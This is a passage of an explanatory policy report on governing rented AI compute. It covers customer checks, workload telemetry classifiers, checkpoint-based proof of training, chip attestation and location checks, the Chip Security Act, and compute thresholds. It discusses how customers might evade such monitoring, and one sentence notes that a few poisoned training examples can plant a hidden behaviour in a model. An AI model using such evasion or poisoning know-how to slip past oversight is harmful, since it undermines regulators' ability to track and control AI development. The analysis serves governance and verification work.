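| Named list | Passes unless Harbourline itself is listed | Same | Same |

A lower ownership threshold would catch more joint ventures, but it could still miss some if only individuals count as owners. The 2024 proposal would have required the names of beneficial owners with at least 25%, and counted only individuals. If the Chinese company's founder owns 40% of its shares, the founder's indirect stake in Harbourline is 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, which is below the threshold. Unless the founder also counts as controlling Harbourline or the Chinese company's stake in it, Harbourline could complete the form truthfully without naming its largest shareholder.

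People can also work out from a published ownership threshold how much they can own without triggering it. A named list avoids this problem and lets the government act on intelligence that no provider has. But listing takes time, and the people behind a listed company can form another one. The headquarters test needs no list and is the best of the three for a government worried about Chinese companies in general. It works badly when a company has no clear parent, which is common in joint ventures.

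None of these tests confirms who will use the chips. If the provider knows that Harbourline's Chinese shareholder will train its own model on them, the November 2026 rule treats that as indirect access.

### Privacy and competition

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and some providers offer systems designed so that even the provider can't see the customer's data. But Egan and Heim argue that KYC doesn't require a provider to look at code or training data, because ordinary billing records are enough to apply the threshold.

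That answer is good for trade secrets but weaker for personal information. Their suggested checks include beneficial owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers. The 2024 proposal dropped national identity numbers as too burdensome, but required providers to record when customers accessed their accounts and from which internet address. The proposal also affected Americans, since a provider has to ask everyone a few questions to find out who is foreign. Commenters raised European and Californian privacy law, and the department answered that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions.

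A duty to report customers to the government would have to override the limits on disclosure that the Cloud Security Act is meant to loosen. High-risk profiles could also lead to discrimination, because a provider that fears a penalty may find it easier to reject a start-up with Chinese directors than to investigate it.

The main competition objection is that customers will move to providers that ask fewer questions. Egan and Heim accepted that this could happen if the United States acted alone, and recommended that it agree on common standards with other countries. The November 2026 rule weakens this objection because BIS expects due diligence from any data centre, American or foreign, that uses the chips covered by the rule. To avoid the checks, a customer would have to find a provider that ignores the rule or uses other chips.

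Smaller providers may still be at a disadvantage, because a company with 20 staff can't spread the cost of a compliance department as widely as Amazon can. The 2024 proposal did not exempt them, on the grounds that attackers could use any unregulated provider. It did let small American resellers adopt the procedures of the company whose services they sold.

Providers could better detect projects split between them if they compared customer lists, but competition law may restrict that. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said companies can generally share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and they suggest a similar arrangement for compute. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which names appear on both their lists without revealing the others. This would catch a developer that uses the same name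 with two providers, but not one that uses a different company for each.

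## Can anyone verify what a rented cluster is being used for?

A provider that knows who its customer is may still need to know what the customer is doing, for example to rely on the US exemption for recommender systems. It can learn part of this from physical measurements. In 2026, three groups of researchers distinguished training from other work at least 96% of the time, using only the physical behaviour of a chip or, in a simulation, of a whole data centre. None tried to find out whose model the chips were training or what it was for. Answering those questions requires the customer's cooperation, special hardware or both.

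### What a provider can see without opening any files

Training repeats a regular cycle. The chips run some data through the model (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each weight should change (the backward pass), and update the weights. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together and exchange results before starting the next cycle. Their power use rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, roughly once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, needs only the forward pass, and the requests arrive at irregular times.

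Heim and colleagues list signals that could help a provider tell these jobs apart. They interviewed six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024 and found that many already collected such data to keep their services running well.

| What the provider sees | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how they are connected | Thousands of chips on one fast network suggest large-scale training |
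| Hours of use | With the chip count, this sets an upper limit on the compute used |
| Power draw | High power with regular dips suggests training, while irregular swings suggest inference |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, repeating exchanges suggest training |
| Traffic to and from the internet | Little traffic for weeks suggests training, while a constant stream of small requests suggests inference |
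| How busy the chips' processors are | Training keeps them steadily busy, while inference varies with demand |
| Precision of the numbers | 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic suggests AI, while scientific simulations often need 64-bit |

The first two signals come from billing records and are hard for a customer to falsify. They can settle some questions without classifying the workload. For example, 700 H100s running at 40% of peak speed perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in a month, which is too few to complete a run of 10^25 operations in that time.

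The last two signals are harder to get. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning they control all the software on the machine, so the provider cannot easily read the chips' internal counters. The provider still controls the network and the power supply.

Power use is a useful signal because training on this scale produces a pattern that is easy to notice. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training jobs that keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months. A facility's power use can also drop within seconds to the idle level, 20–25% of full power, and recover just as quickly. Grid operators have to plan for such swings, so some may already have the measurements a regulator would want.

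### Four jobs for the provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers take on four roles. As securers, they would protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and their use of compute. As verifiers, they would check who customers are and whether their workloads match what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

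A 2024 assessment found that cloud providers could fill some oversight roles more easily than others. Record keeping was the easiest. Ordinary security would stop opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. Providers could probably verify the type and size of a large job, but not finer details such as which model it involved. They could close an account, but they had no way to block one model while leaving the customer's other work alone.

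In practice, a provider would ask a large customer what it planned to run, then use software to compare the answer with the signals in the table. Staff would investigate any mismatch or inconclusive result. The customer's declaration gives the provider a specific claim to test, and a false one could be grounds for ending the contract.

These checks all depend on the provider wanting to know how its cluster is used. Heim and colleagues worry about AI developers that run their own data centres, who would be checking themselves, and suggest direct inspections and whistleblower schemes. Some rentals raise a similar problem, because a provider that relies on one customer's money, as Megaspeed apparently did on Alibaba's, has little reason to report what its power meter shows.

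### Three experiments on recognising training

The experiments of 2026 differ most in where the sensor is, which determines whom a regulator has to trust.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect whether a chip was training a model. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop GPU to the Blackwell B200 data-centre chip. The jobs included training, inference, physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier, which used 30 seconds of readings at a time, was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

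The classifier also scored over 99% on ordinary jobs run on types of chip that weren't in its training data. This matters because providers buy new chips every year and can't repeat all the experiments each time.

The classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.06% is a problem for continuous monitoring. A day contains 2,880 half-minute periods, so at this rate a chip that did nothing but inference would appear to be training in about 88 of them. A provider could average the results over many hours and chips, which would help if the errors were random. But if one customer's simulation resembles training, the classifier may make the same mistake all day.

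The readings also pass through software that the machine's operator controls. That is acceptable when an honest provider is monitoring a customer, but a provider could send false readings to a government that is monitoring it.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Training was easiest to recognise while the chip was updating the weights, because it then spends its time moving data in and out of memory and draws power in a distinctive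 way.

An inspector who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the operator's software. But someone has to install the probes and probably guard them too. The experiment also used only one chip, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands, and the models were small, with 4 to 21 billion parameters.

A meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the once-a-second rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data centre. This rhythm drifts because each step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or when a network link is congested. A test for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. They instead used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most likely path of a drifting frequency over time.

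The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter only had to take two readings a second. However, the test used a simulated data centre in which one job used 90% of the computing power. A real building with 20 tenants would produce a much more confusing signal, so an inspector would want a separate meter for each large customer. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the method detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would cause false alarms.

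Together, the experiments are good evidence that a provider can recognise large-scale training by an ordinary customer, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a busy commercial data centre. Heim and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier studies, in which researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Customers may also disguise their workloads, so accuracy on ordinary jobs is a best case.

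### Can a provider tell a recommender from a language model?

The distinction the experiments draw between training and inference is mostly irrelevant to the November 2026 rule. The rule covers running a chatbot as well as training one, so showing that a customer is only doing inference doesn't remove the need for a licence. The exemption depends on whether the system is a commercial recommender.

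Neither of the experiments on real chips tested whether a classifier can tell different types of AI model apart. Gargiulo and Kulp's AI workloads were all language models, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier only had to separate training from everything else. The most relevant evidence is an older study from 2022, which Heim and colleagues cite. Its classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

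A traditional recommender keeps enormous tables with a row of numbers for each user and each product or video, and spends much of its time looking up rows, which strains a chip's memory. A language model spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers, which strains the chip's arithmetic units. A provider can measure both kinds of strain, so it may be able to tell the two apart. But some newer recommenders have the same basic design as language models, which would make them much harder to distinguish. A classifier could also fail on recommenders built a year after the ones it was trained on.

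A perfect classifier still couldn't fully determine whether a customer qualifies for the exemption, because no electrical signal shows whether a recommender is commercial. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. For now, a provider that wants to rely on the exemption needs a written declaration from the customer and preferably some right to inspect, with power and network data as a check on both.

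### Proving a training run from saved checkpoints

A customer could go further and prove what it trained. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for this, named after a language model from 2022. Its purpose is to let a government or an international body check large training runs without seeing the developer's secrets. It has four steps:

1. At random times, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change, and stores it where the developer can't alter it.
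2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, which consists of the settings, the data in the order used, and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check that nobody has tampered with them, and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer has to supply a transcript that explains it.
4. The inspectors test the transcript by repeating a few short stretches of the training. They start from one checkpoint, use the recorded data, and see whether they arrive close to the next one.

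At first, the developer hands over only hashes of the transcript. It then reveals the data and weights on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors learn whether the transcript is genuine and the run obeyed the rules, but don't take away the model or the data.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If *q* is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of an illegal run, the chance that *s* chips all lack it is about (1 − *q*)^*s*. To find evidence with probability *p*, the inspectors therefore need

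*s* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and within 30 days performs about 10^25 operations beyond a legal limit. Shavit assumes that the chips run at full speed, so the job needs about 3,800 of them, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one during the job. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a hash from the job, *q*, is therefore 0.038 × 0.95, or about 0.036. Inspectors would need to check about 63 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching the company. A smaller job would use fewer chips, so catching it would take more inspections.

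The fourth step was the weakest in 2023. Shavit noted that researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts, and he left a secure method as an open problem. Even an honest developer's results might not match an auditor's, because repeating a calculation on a different chip usually gives a slightly different answer. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last digits, and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that an auditor therefore can't just check whether two results are identical.

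The company Gensyn trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same result, even on a different kind of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which forces every chip to add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. This slows the computation somewhat. No single ordinary machine could repeat the whole run, so the paper proposes that many volunteers each check a few steps.

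Exact repetition makes it much harder to pass off a false transcript, because inspectors no longer have to allow for small differences. But Gensyn published its data, code and checkpoints, which a company like Alibaba or OpenAI would not do. The largest models are also hundreds of times bigger than Gensyn's.

*SciCheck* (2026) accepts small differences and focuses on preventing developers from changing their records later. The developer divides the run into short segments and regularly publishes a single hash of all the recent checkpoints. Only a random sample of the segments is checked, and the developer can delete the rest. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would miss all of them about 4% of the time. But Donaghy and colleagues warn that sampling can overlook a few harmful pieces of training data, which may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. This weakness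 matters more for safety rules than for export controls, which are mainly about who gets the compute.

Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove facts about a finished model, such as how well it predicts texts an auditor chooses, while keeping the weights secret. Producing a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The method is this fast because it leaves out the training process, so a regulator would not learn how much compute went into the model or whose chips the developer used.

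A valid transcript shows that a run took place, but the developer may have carried out another that it didn't declare. Shavit deals with this by requiring an explanation for every hash on every inspected chip. Inspectors could also compare the compute in the declared runs with the chip-hours on the provider's bills and ask about any large gap. In a rental, the developer has the transcripts and the provider has the chips and the bills, so an inspector would need both to cooperate. The November 2026 rule doesn't require any of these records, though BIS could perhaps ask for them as a condition of a licence.

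### Signed statements from the chip

Hardware attestation could give a provider similar information without repeating any training. A chip with this feature holds a secret key, installed by its maker, that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. When the chip starts a job, it hashes the software it is running and signs the hash with the key. Anyone with the maker's public records can check the signature. Heim and colleagues point out that Nvidia's H100 has such a protected mode, as do many data-centre processors from AMD and Intel, and that cloud companies increasingly offer it to customers.

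This could help with the recommender exemption. A shopping company would show its program to an independent auditor, who would confirm that it is a recommender and record its hash. The rented chips would then sign statements that they were running a program with that hash. The provider could check the signatures without seeing the program. However, the hash has to cover everything that determines what the program does. Many AI programs can train almost any model, depending on the settings and data they load, so a hash of the program alone would prove very little.

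*Training Witnesses* (2026) extends the idea to a whole training run. It links signed statements to a record of the run and to the final weights. A verifier accepts a claim about the run only if the signatures come from known software, the record contains the training method the developer declared in advance, and the finished model belongs to that record.

Attestation could also make Rahman and Tajdari's method safe to use with a provider that a government doesn't trust. They say the chip would have to protect the readings from tampering, sign them so that nobody could replace them in transit, and prove that the monitoring software was the approved version.

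The basic technology is commercially available, but using it to prove to a regulator what a rented cluster is being used for is much less mature. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had fully validated such methods in real operations, and *Training Witnesses* is still a research design.

Physical access is the main weakness. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but argues that most attacks leave damage that an inspector could see. Renting helps because the customer never touches the chip. The provider does have physical access, so signed statements are most convincing when the government distrusts the customer but trusts the provider.

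### Measuring a chip's location by signal delay

A signed message can also show roughly where a chip is. Suppose the US government trusts a server in Singapore, and an exporter says its chips are in Johor, just across the border.

1. The server sends a chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

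No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the server two milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip must be within 300 km, because the signal had to travel both ways in that time. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from the server, could not reply in less than 30 milliseconds.

A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided that its key is still secret. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, because a busy network can delay a message from the next building. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips. It also works only when the chips are switched on, so it could not have located the servers that BIS inspectors found in their crates at Megaspeed's site in Malaysia.

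The method does not identify who is using the chip, so most of the rentals described earlier would pass, including INF Tech's in Jakarta and Tencent's in Osaka.

Tracking the location of chips would be more useful against smuggling than for verifying what a rented cluster is being used for. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a CSET article (Tavenner, 2026), cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If smuggling became harder, renting would become more attractive, so governments would have even more reason to find out who uses the chips that stay where they are supposed to be.

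### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act. An August text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which is more flexible than the earlier one. It requires a "chip security mechanism" that can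 show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and it lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, such as signal-delay checks or periodic visits to the buyer's site.

Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a company could prepare for them, and that the one-year deadline is too long. The first objection is more serious. Shavit's calculation, for example, only works if the company can't predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

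The bill would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. In July 2026, the chip bill was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill in November and expected to publish the final text in December.

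The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is believable because the physics is simple and the H100 can already sign messages, but checking millions of chips in dozens of countries would be a much bigger job than checking one.

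The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the location feature to compromise systems that depend on the chips in the United States and allied countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that signal-delay checks protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. It adds that BIS could approve more exports if the agency could check where the chips went.

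A chip that only signs a random number reveals little more than its identity and rough location. But every new feature in a chip's built-in software can contain bugs, and a foreign buyer has to take the maker's word that the feature does nothing else. The danger would be much greater if the same feature could also switch the chip off, as some proposals for controlling use would require.

### Meters and licences inside the chip

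A metered chip would count the operations it performs and regularly sign the total, so a provider or regulator would not have to rely on estimates from bills. A licensed chip would also need a signed licence from the government or the chipmaker for a certain amount of computing, and would slow down or stop once it had used that amount. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by James Petrie to enforce export controls in this way through the chip's built-in software, without a constant network connection.

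Chipmakers have restricted particular uses before. Shavit mentions that Nvidia once used built-in software to limit how fast some of its graphics chips could mine cryptocurrency. But that was a commercial decision about consumer products, and the limit had to withstand miners rather than foreign governments.

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, secure components that could check a chip's work against many different rules, such as an agreed cap on the size of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the flexHEG framework as still early in its design. It also warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Developers increasingly improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it responds, so a limit on training alone would miss part of what makes a model capable.

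Licensing requires more trust than location checks do, because whoever issues the licences can shut down a data centre in another country. A hospital in Malaysia might reasonably hesitate to depend on chips that stop working if Washington doesn't renew a licence. It would also worry that hackers could steal the key that signs the licences. As a partial answer, Shavit proposes that chipmakers publish the designs of their security components so that buyers can look for hidden functions. He notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to adopt one such open design. Even with a published design, buyers would still depend on whoever issues the licences.

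For rented compute, a licence would also need information from the provider about who the customer is. The chip can count operations and recognise approved software, but it can't determine whether the customer is a Singaporean start-up or a subsidiary of Alibaba. The licence would therefore be only as reliable as the provider's customer checks.

None of these features would help much with verifying clusters already running. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his system needs, and that it might not be possible to add those features later. Newer chips have better security hardware, so software updates might add location checks or signed readings to some of them. But providers can't add a meter that needs new circuits until they replace their machines.

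## How much compute should trigger a control?

Most rules on rented compute apply only above some amount, so that a provider doesn't have to investigate a student who rents one chip for an afternoon. In its November 2026 rule, BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. Whether that is the right amount depends on what a developer can do with 760 H100s, which changes every year.

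### Chips, chip-hours or operations

A threshold can count the chips a customer has available at one time, the chip-hours it uses over a period, or the total operations in one training run. The November 2026 rule counts available chips, weighted by speed, while Executive Order 14110 counted operations.

The choice of measure matters, as three hypothetical customers show. Suppose they all rent H100s and get 40% of peak speed, and the thresholds are 12,000,000 TPP, a million chip-hours a year and 10^24 operations in one run.

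| Customer | Aggregate TPP | Chip-hours in a year | Operations in largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 chips for ten days, one run | 31.6 million (over) | 480,000 (under) | 6.8 × 10^23 (under) |
| 700 chips for a year, one run | 11.1 million (under) | 6.1 million (over) | 8.7 × 10^24 (over) |
| 700 chips for a year, twenty equal runs | 11.1 million (under) | 6.1 million (over) | 4.4 × 10^23 (under) |

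The only customer above the TPP threshold did less than a tenth as much computing as either of the others.

Counting chips suits an export rule because the number is in the contract, and a seller has to know before shipping whether it needs a licence. Chip-hours are a better measure of how much compute a customer has used, but a provider knows the total only afterwards, and it has to weight the hours by chip type because an hour on a Blackwell chip provides more compute than two hours on an H100. Counting the operations in a training run comes closest to measuring the model itself, but someone has to decide where one run ends and the next begins, which is hard when a developer trains a model, adjusts it and resumes from a saved copy.

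Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their compute in chip-hours, labelled by type of work. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. They aim to slow AI research, but the same kind of log would help with a chip-hour threshold.

Proposals for international agreements often combine several measures of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and regulate clusters faster than 16 H100s. Two others would regulate training runs above 10^25 operations and ban them above 10^27. One of these would also regulate clusters above 10^17 operations per second, and the other would regulate those above 10^18. The BIS threshold is 7.5 × 10^17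 operations per second at 16 bits, which is between those two cluster thresholds and about 47 times the speed of 16 H100s.

### What fits under 12,000,000 TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to keep chips from providing enough computing power to train or run advanced models. The table shows how long a cluster just under the threshold, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, would need to repeat some well-known training runs.

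| Model | Training compute (operations) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 years |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 years |

The training figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Meta, which made Llama, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported their own figures, while the research organisation Epoch AI estimated those for OpenAI's two models. As before, 8-bit training could halve the times.

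A Chinese company could therefore repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run without crossing the threshold, but repeating GPT-5's that way would take too long to be useful. This threshold is reasonable if the aim is to stop large training runs.

Figures for 2026 models are scarcer, and people disagree about them. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that public estimates have usually been too high. A few days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

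Both could be right, because Anthropic said "most" and its largest models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a forum thread started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, and guesses 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0. There seem to be no public compute figures for the leading Chinese models of 2026, including Kimi K3, so it is hard to tell how far above the threshold their developers need to go.

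The threshold is much less of an obstacle to running a model than to training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte and fits on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A customer just under the threshold of 760 H100s could run about 47 copies. BIS may have wanted to limit large chatbot services rather than all use of advanced models.

### Does training compute still track capability?

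Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. They placed many models and tests on a single scale so they could compare how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same level. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports other estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

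This range greatly affects which models could be trained under a fixed threshold. Training GPT-5 would take seven years on a cluster just under 12,000,000 TPP. The next table shows how long it would take to train an equally capable model on the same cluster after one or two years of progress.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.3 years | 9 months |
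| 6 times | 14 months | 10 weeks |
| 60 times | 6 weeks | 17 hours |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic. A commenter on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

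Small clusters may also benefit less from algorithmic improvements than the table suggests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements work better in larger runs. In an invented example, a new design saves 10% of the compute in a small run and 75% in a very large one. Developers also need compute to find such improvements (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025), so limiting a company's chips may slow its research as well as its training, although the company can still read what others publish.

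Training has also changed. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. This stage took 90–99% of a model's training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now follow pretraining with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

Anthropic's data show how much training after pretraining can add to a model's capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. This is good evidence against a threshold that counts only pretraining compute,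 but weaker evidence against one that counts all training compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

Longer computing at the time of the answer can also make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests counting both:

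score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute)

If *a* and *b* are equal, a hundredfold increase in inference makes up for a hundredfold cut in training. But nobody knows the inference figure when training ends, because it depends on how each user later runs the model. A threshold on available chips avoids this problem because it applies whether the chips are used to train a model or to run one.

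Training compute is hardest to count when a model learns from another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Suppose a developer has a strong model write a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, using 100 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, that takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, which a rule could reasonably add to the new model's total. But the strong model may have taken 10^26 operations to train. Leaving those out would miss most of the compute behind the new model, while including them would give a start-up that trained a small model on a chatbot's answers a total similar to a frontier developer's.

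Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, raises a similar problem. It typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, a cluster just under the BIS threshold could fine-tune a published model pretrained with 10^25 operations in less than four days.

Training compute is a fair guide to capability among models built from scratch at about the same time, but a poor one for models built several years apart or on top of other models. The researcher Sara Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely, and recommends updating them and adding other measures.

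That defence works better for a safety law than for an export control, because a safety regulator can test the model, while a BIS licensing officer usually has to decide before the model exists.

### Training one model in several places

The November 2026 rule counts the total number of chips in one data centre or in linked data centres, so it matters how well a developer can train a model on chips that are far apart.

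In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and average their results after every step, about once a second. For a model with 12 billion weights, each exchange is about 24 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A 400-gigabit-per-second data-centre link can carry that in half a second. A 2-gigabit-per-second line between cities would take 96 seconds, and the chips would be idle for nearly all of that time.

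DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers introduced in 2023, reduces how often the sites need to communicate. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Each of *k* sites starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains its own copy for *H* steps without contacting the others, and ends with weights θ_i.
3. Each site calculates its total change, Δ_i = θ_i − θ.
4. The sites average their changes and use the result to update the shared weights.

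In its simplest form, the update is

θ_new = θ + *s* × (Δ_1 + … + Δ_k) ÷ *k*

where *s* sets the size of the step. If *H* is 100, the sites exchange data once every 100 steps, so the 96-second transfer adds only about a second per step. They can also compress the data or keep training while it travels.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that the method tolerates unreliable connections and becomes more effective as models get larger. But *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* notes that most studies measure how well the models predict text, and that researchers know less about how well the models perform practical tasks after fine-tuning.

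The largest public demonstrations are still well below the frontier. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduced a newer version, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it needed 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary training and matched the quality of training in a single data centre. Covenant-72B, also from 2026, has 72 billion parameters. Rahman reports that its developers compressed the exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model that size takes about 4.3 × 10^23 operations for each trillion tokens, or about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's total.

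Nobody has publicly trained a model of GPT-5's size this way, so estimates of the efficiency lost at that scale come from simulation. Rahman's model multiplies three main factors:

efficiency = synchronisation × compression × averaging

Infrequent synchronisation wastes about 2–10% of the computing, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging is the main problem, because copies that train separately learn different things, and their average can be worse than any of them. In the runs Rahman simulated, averaging efficiency ranged from 90% down to 15%. With synchronisation at 91% and compression at 99%, total efficiency is therefore between about 81% and 14%, and it falls as the number of sites grows. Each site's limited memory can also force the developer to train a smaller model than it would choose for the same amount of computing.

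A developer may lose little of its computing power by spreading training over a few large sites, but would waste most of it by using hundreds of small ones. Companies have good reasons unrelated to export controls for using several sites. A common one is that a single location may not have enough power. Rahman cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov that describes 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total.

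Distributed training weakens rules that count each site separately, but it doesn't make compute thresholds useless. The developer still needs at least as many chips in total as it would at a single site, and somebody has to own them, power them and rent them out.

### Who adds up the chips?

| Counted for each | Who can do the sum | What the sum misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The operator | The customer's chips elsewhere |
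| Provider | The provider | The customer's chips at other providers |
| Customer | The customer, or an agency that hears from every provider | Chips rented in names that nobody has linked to the customer |

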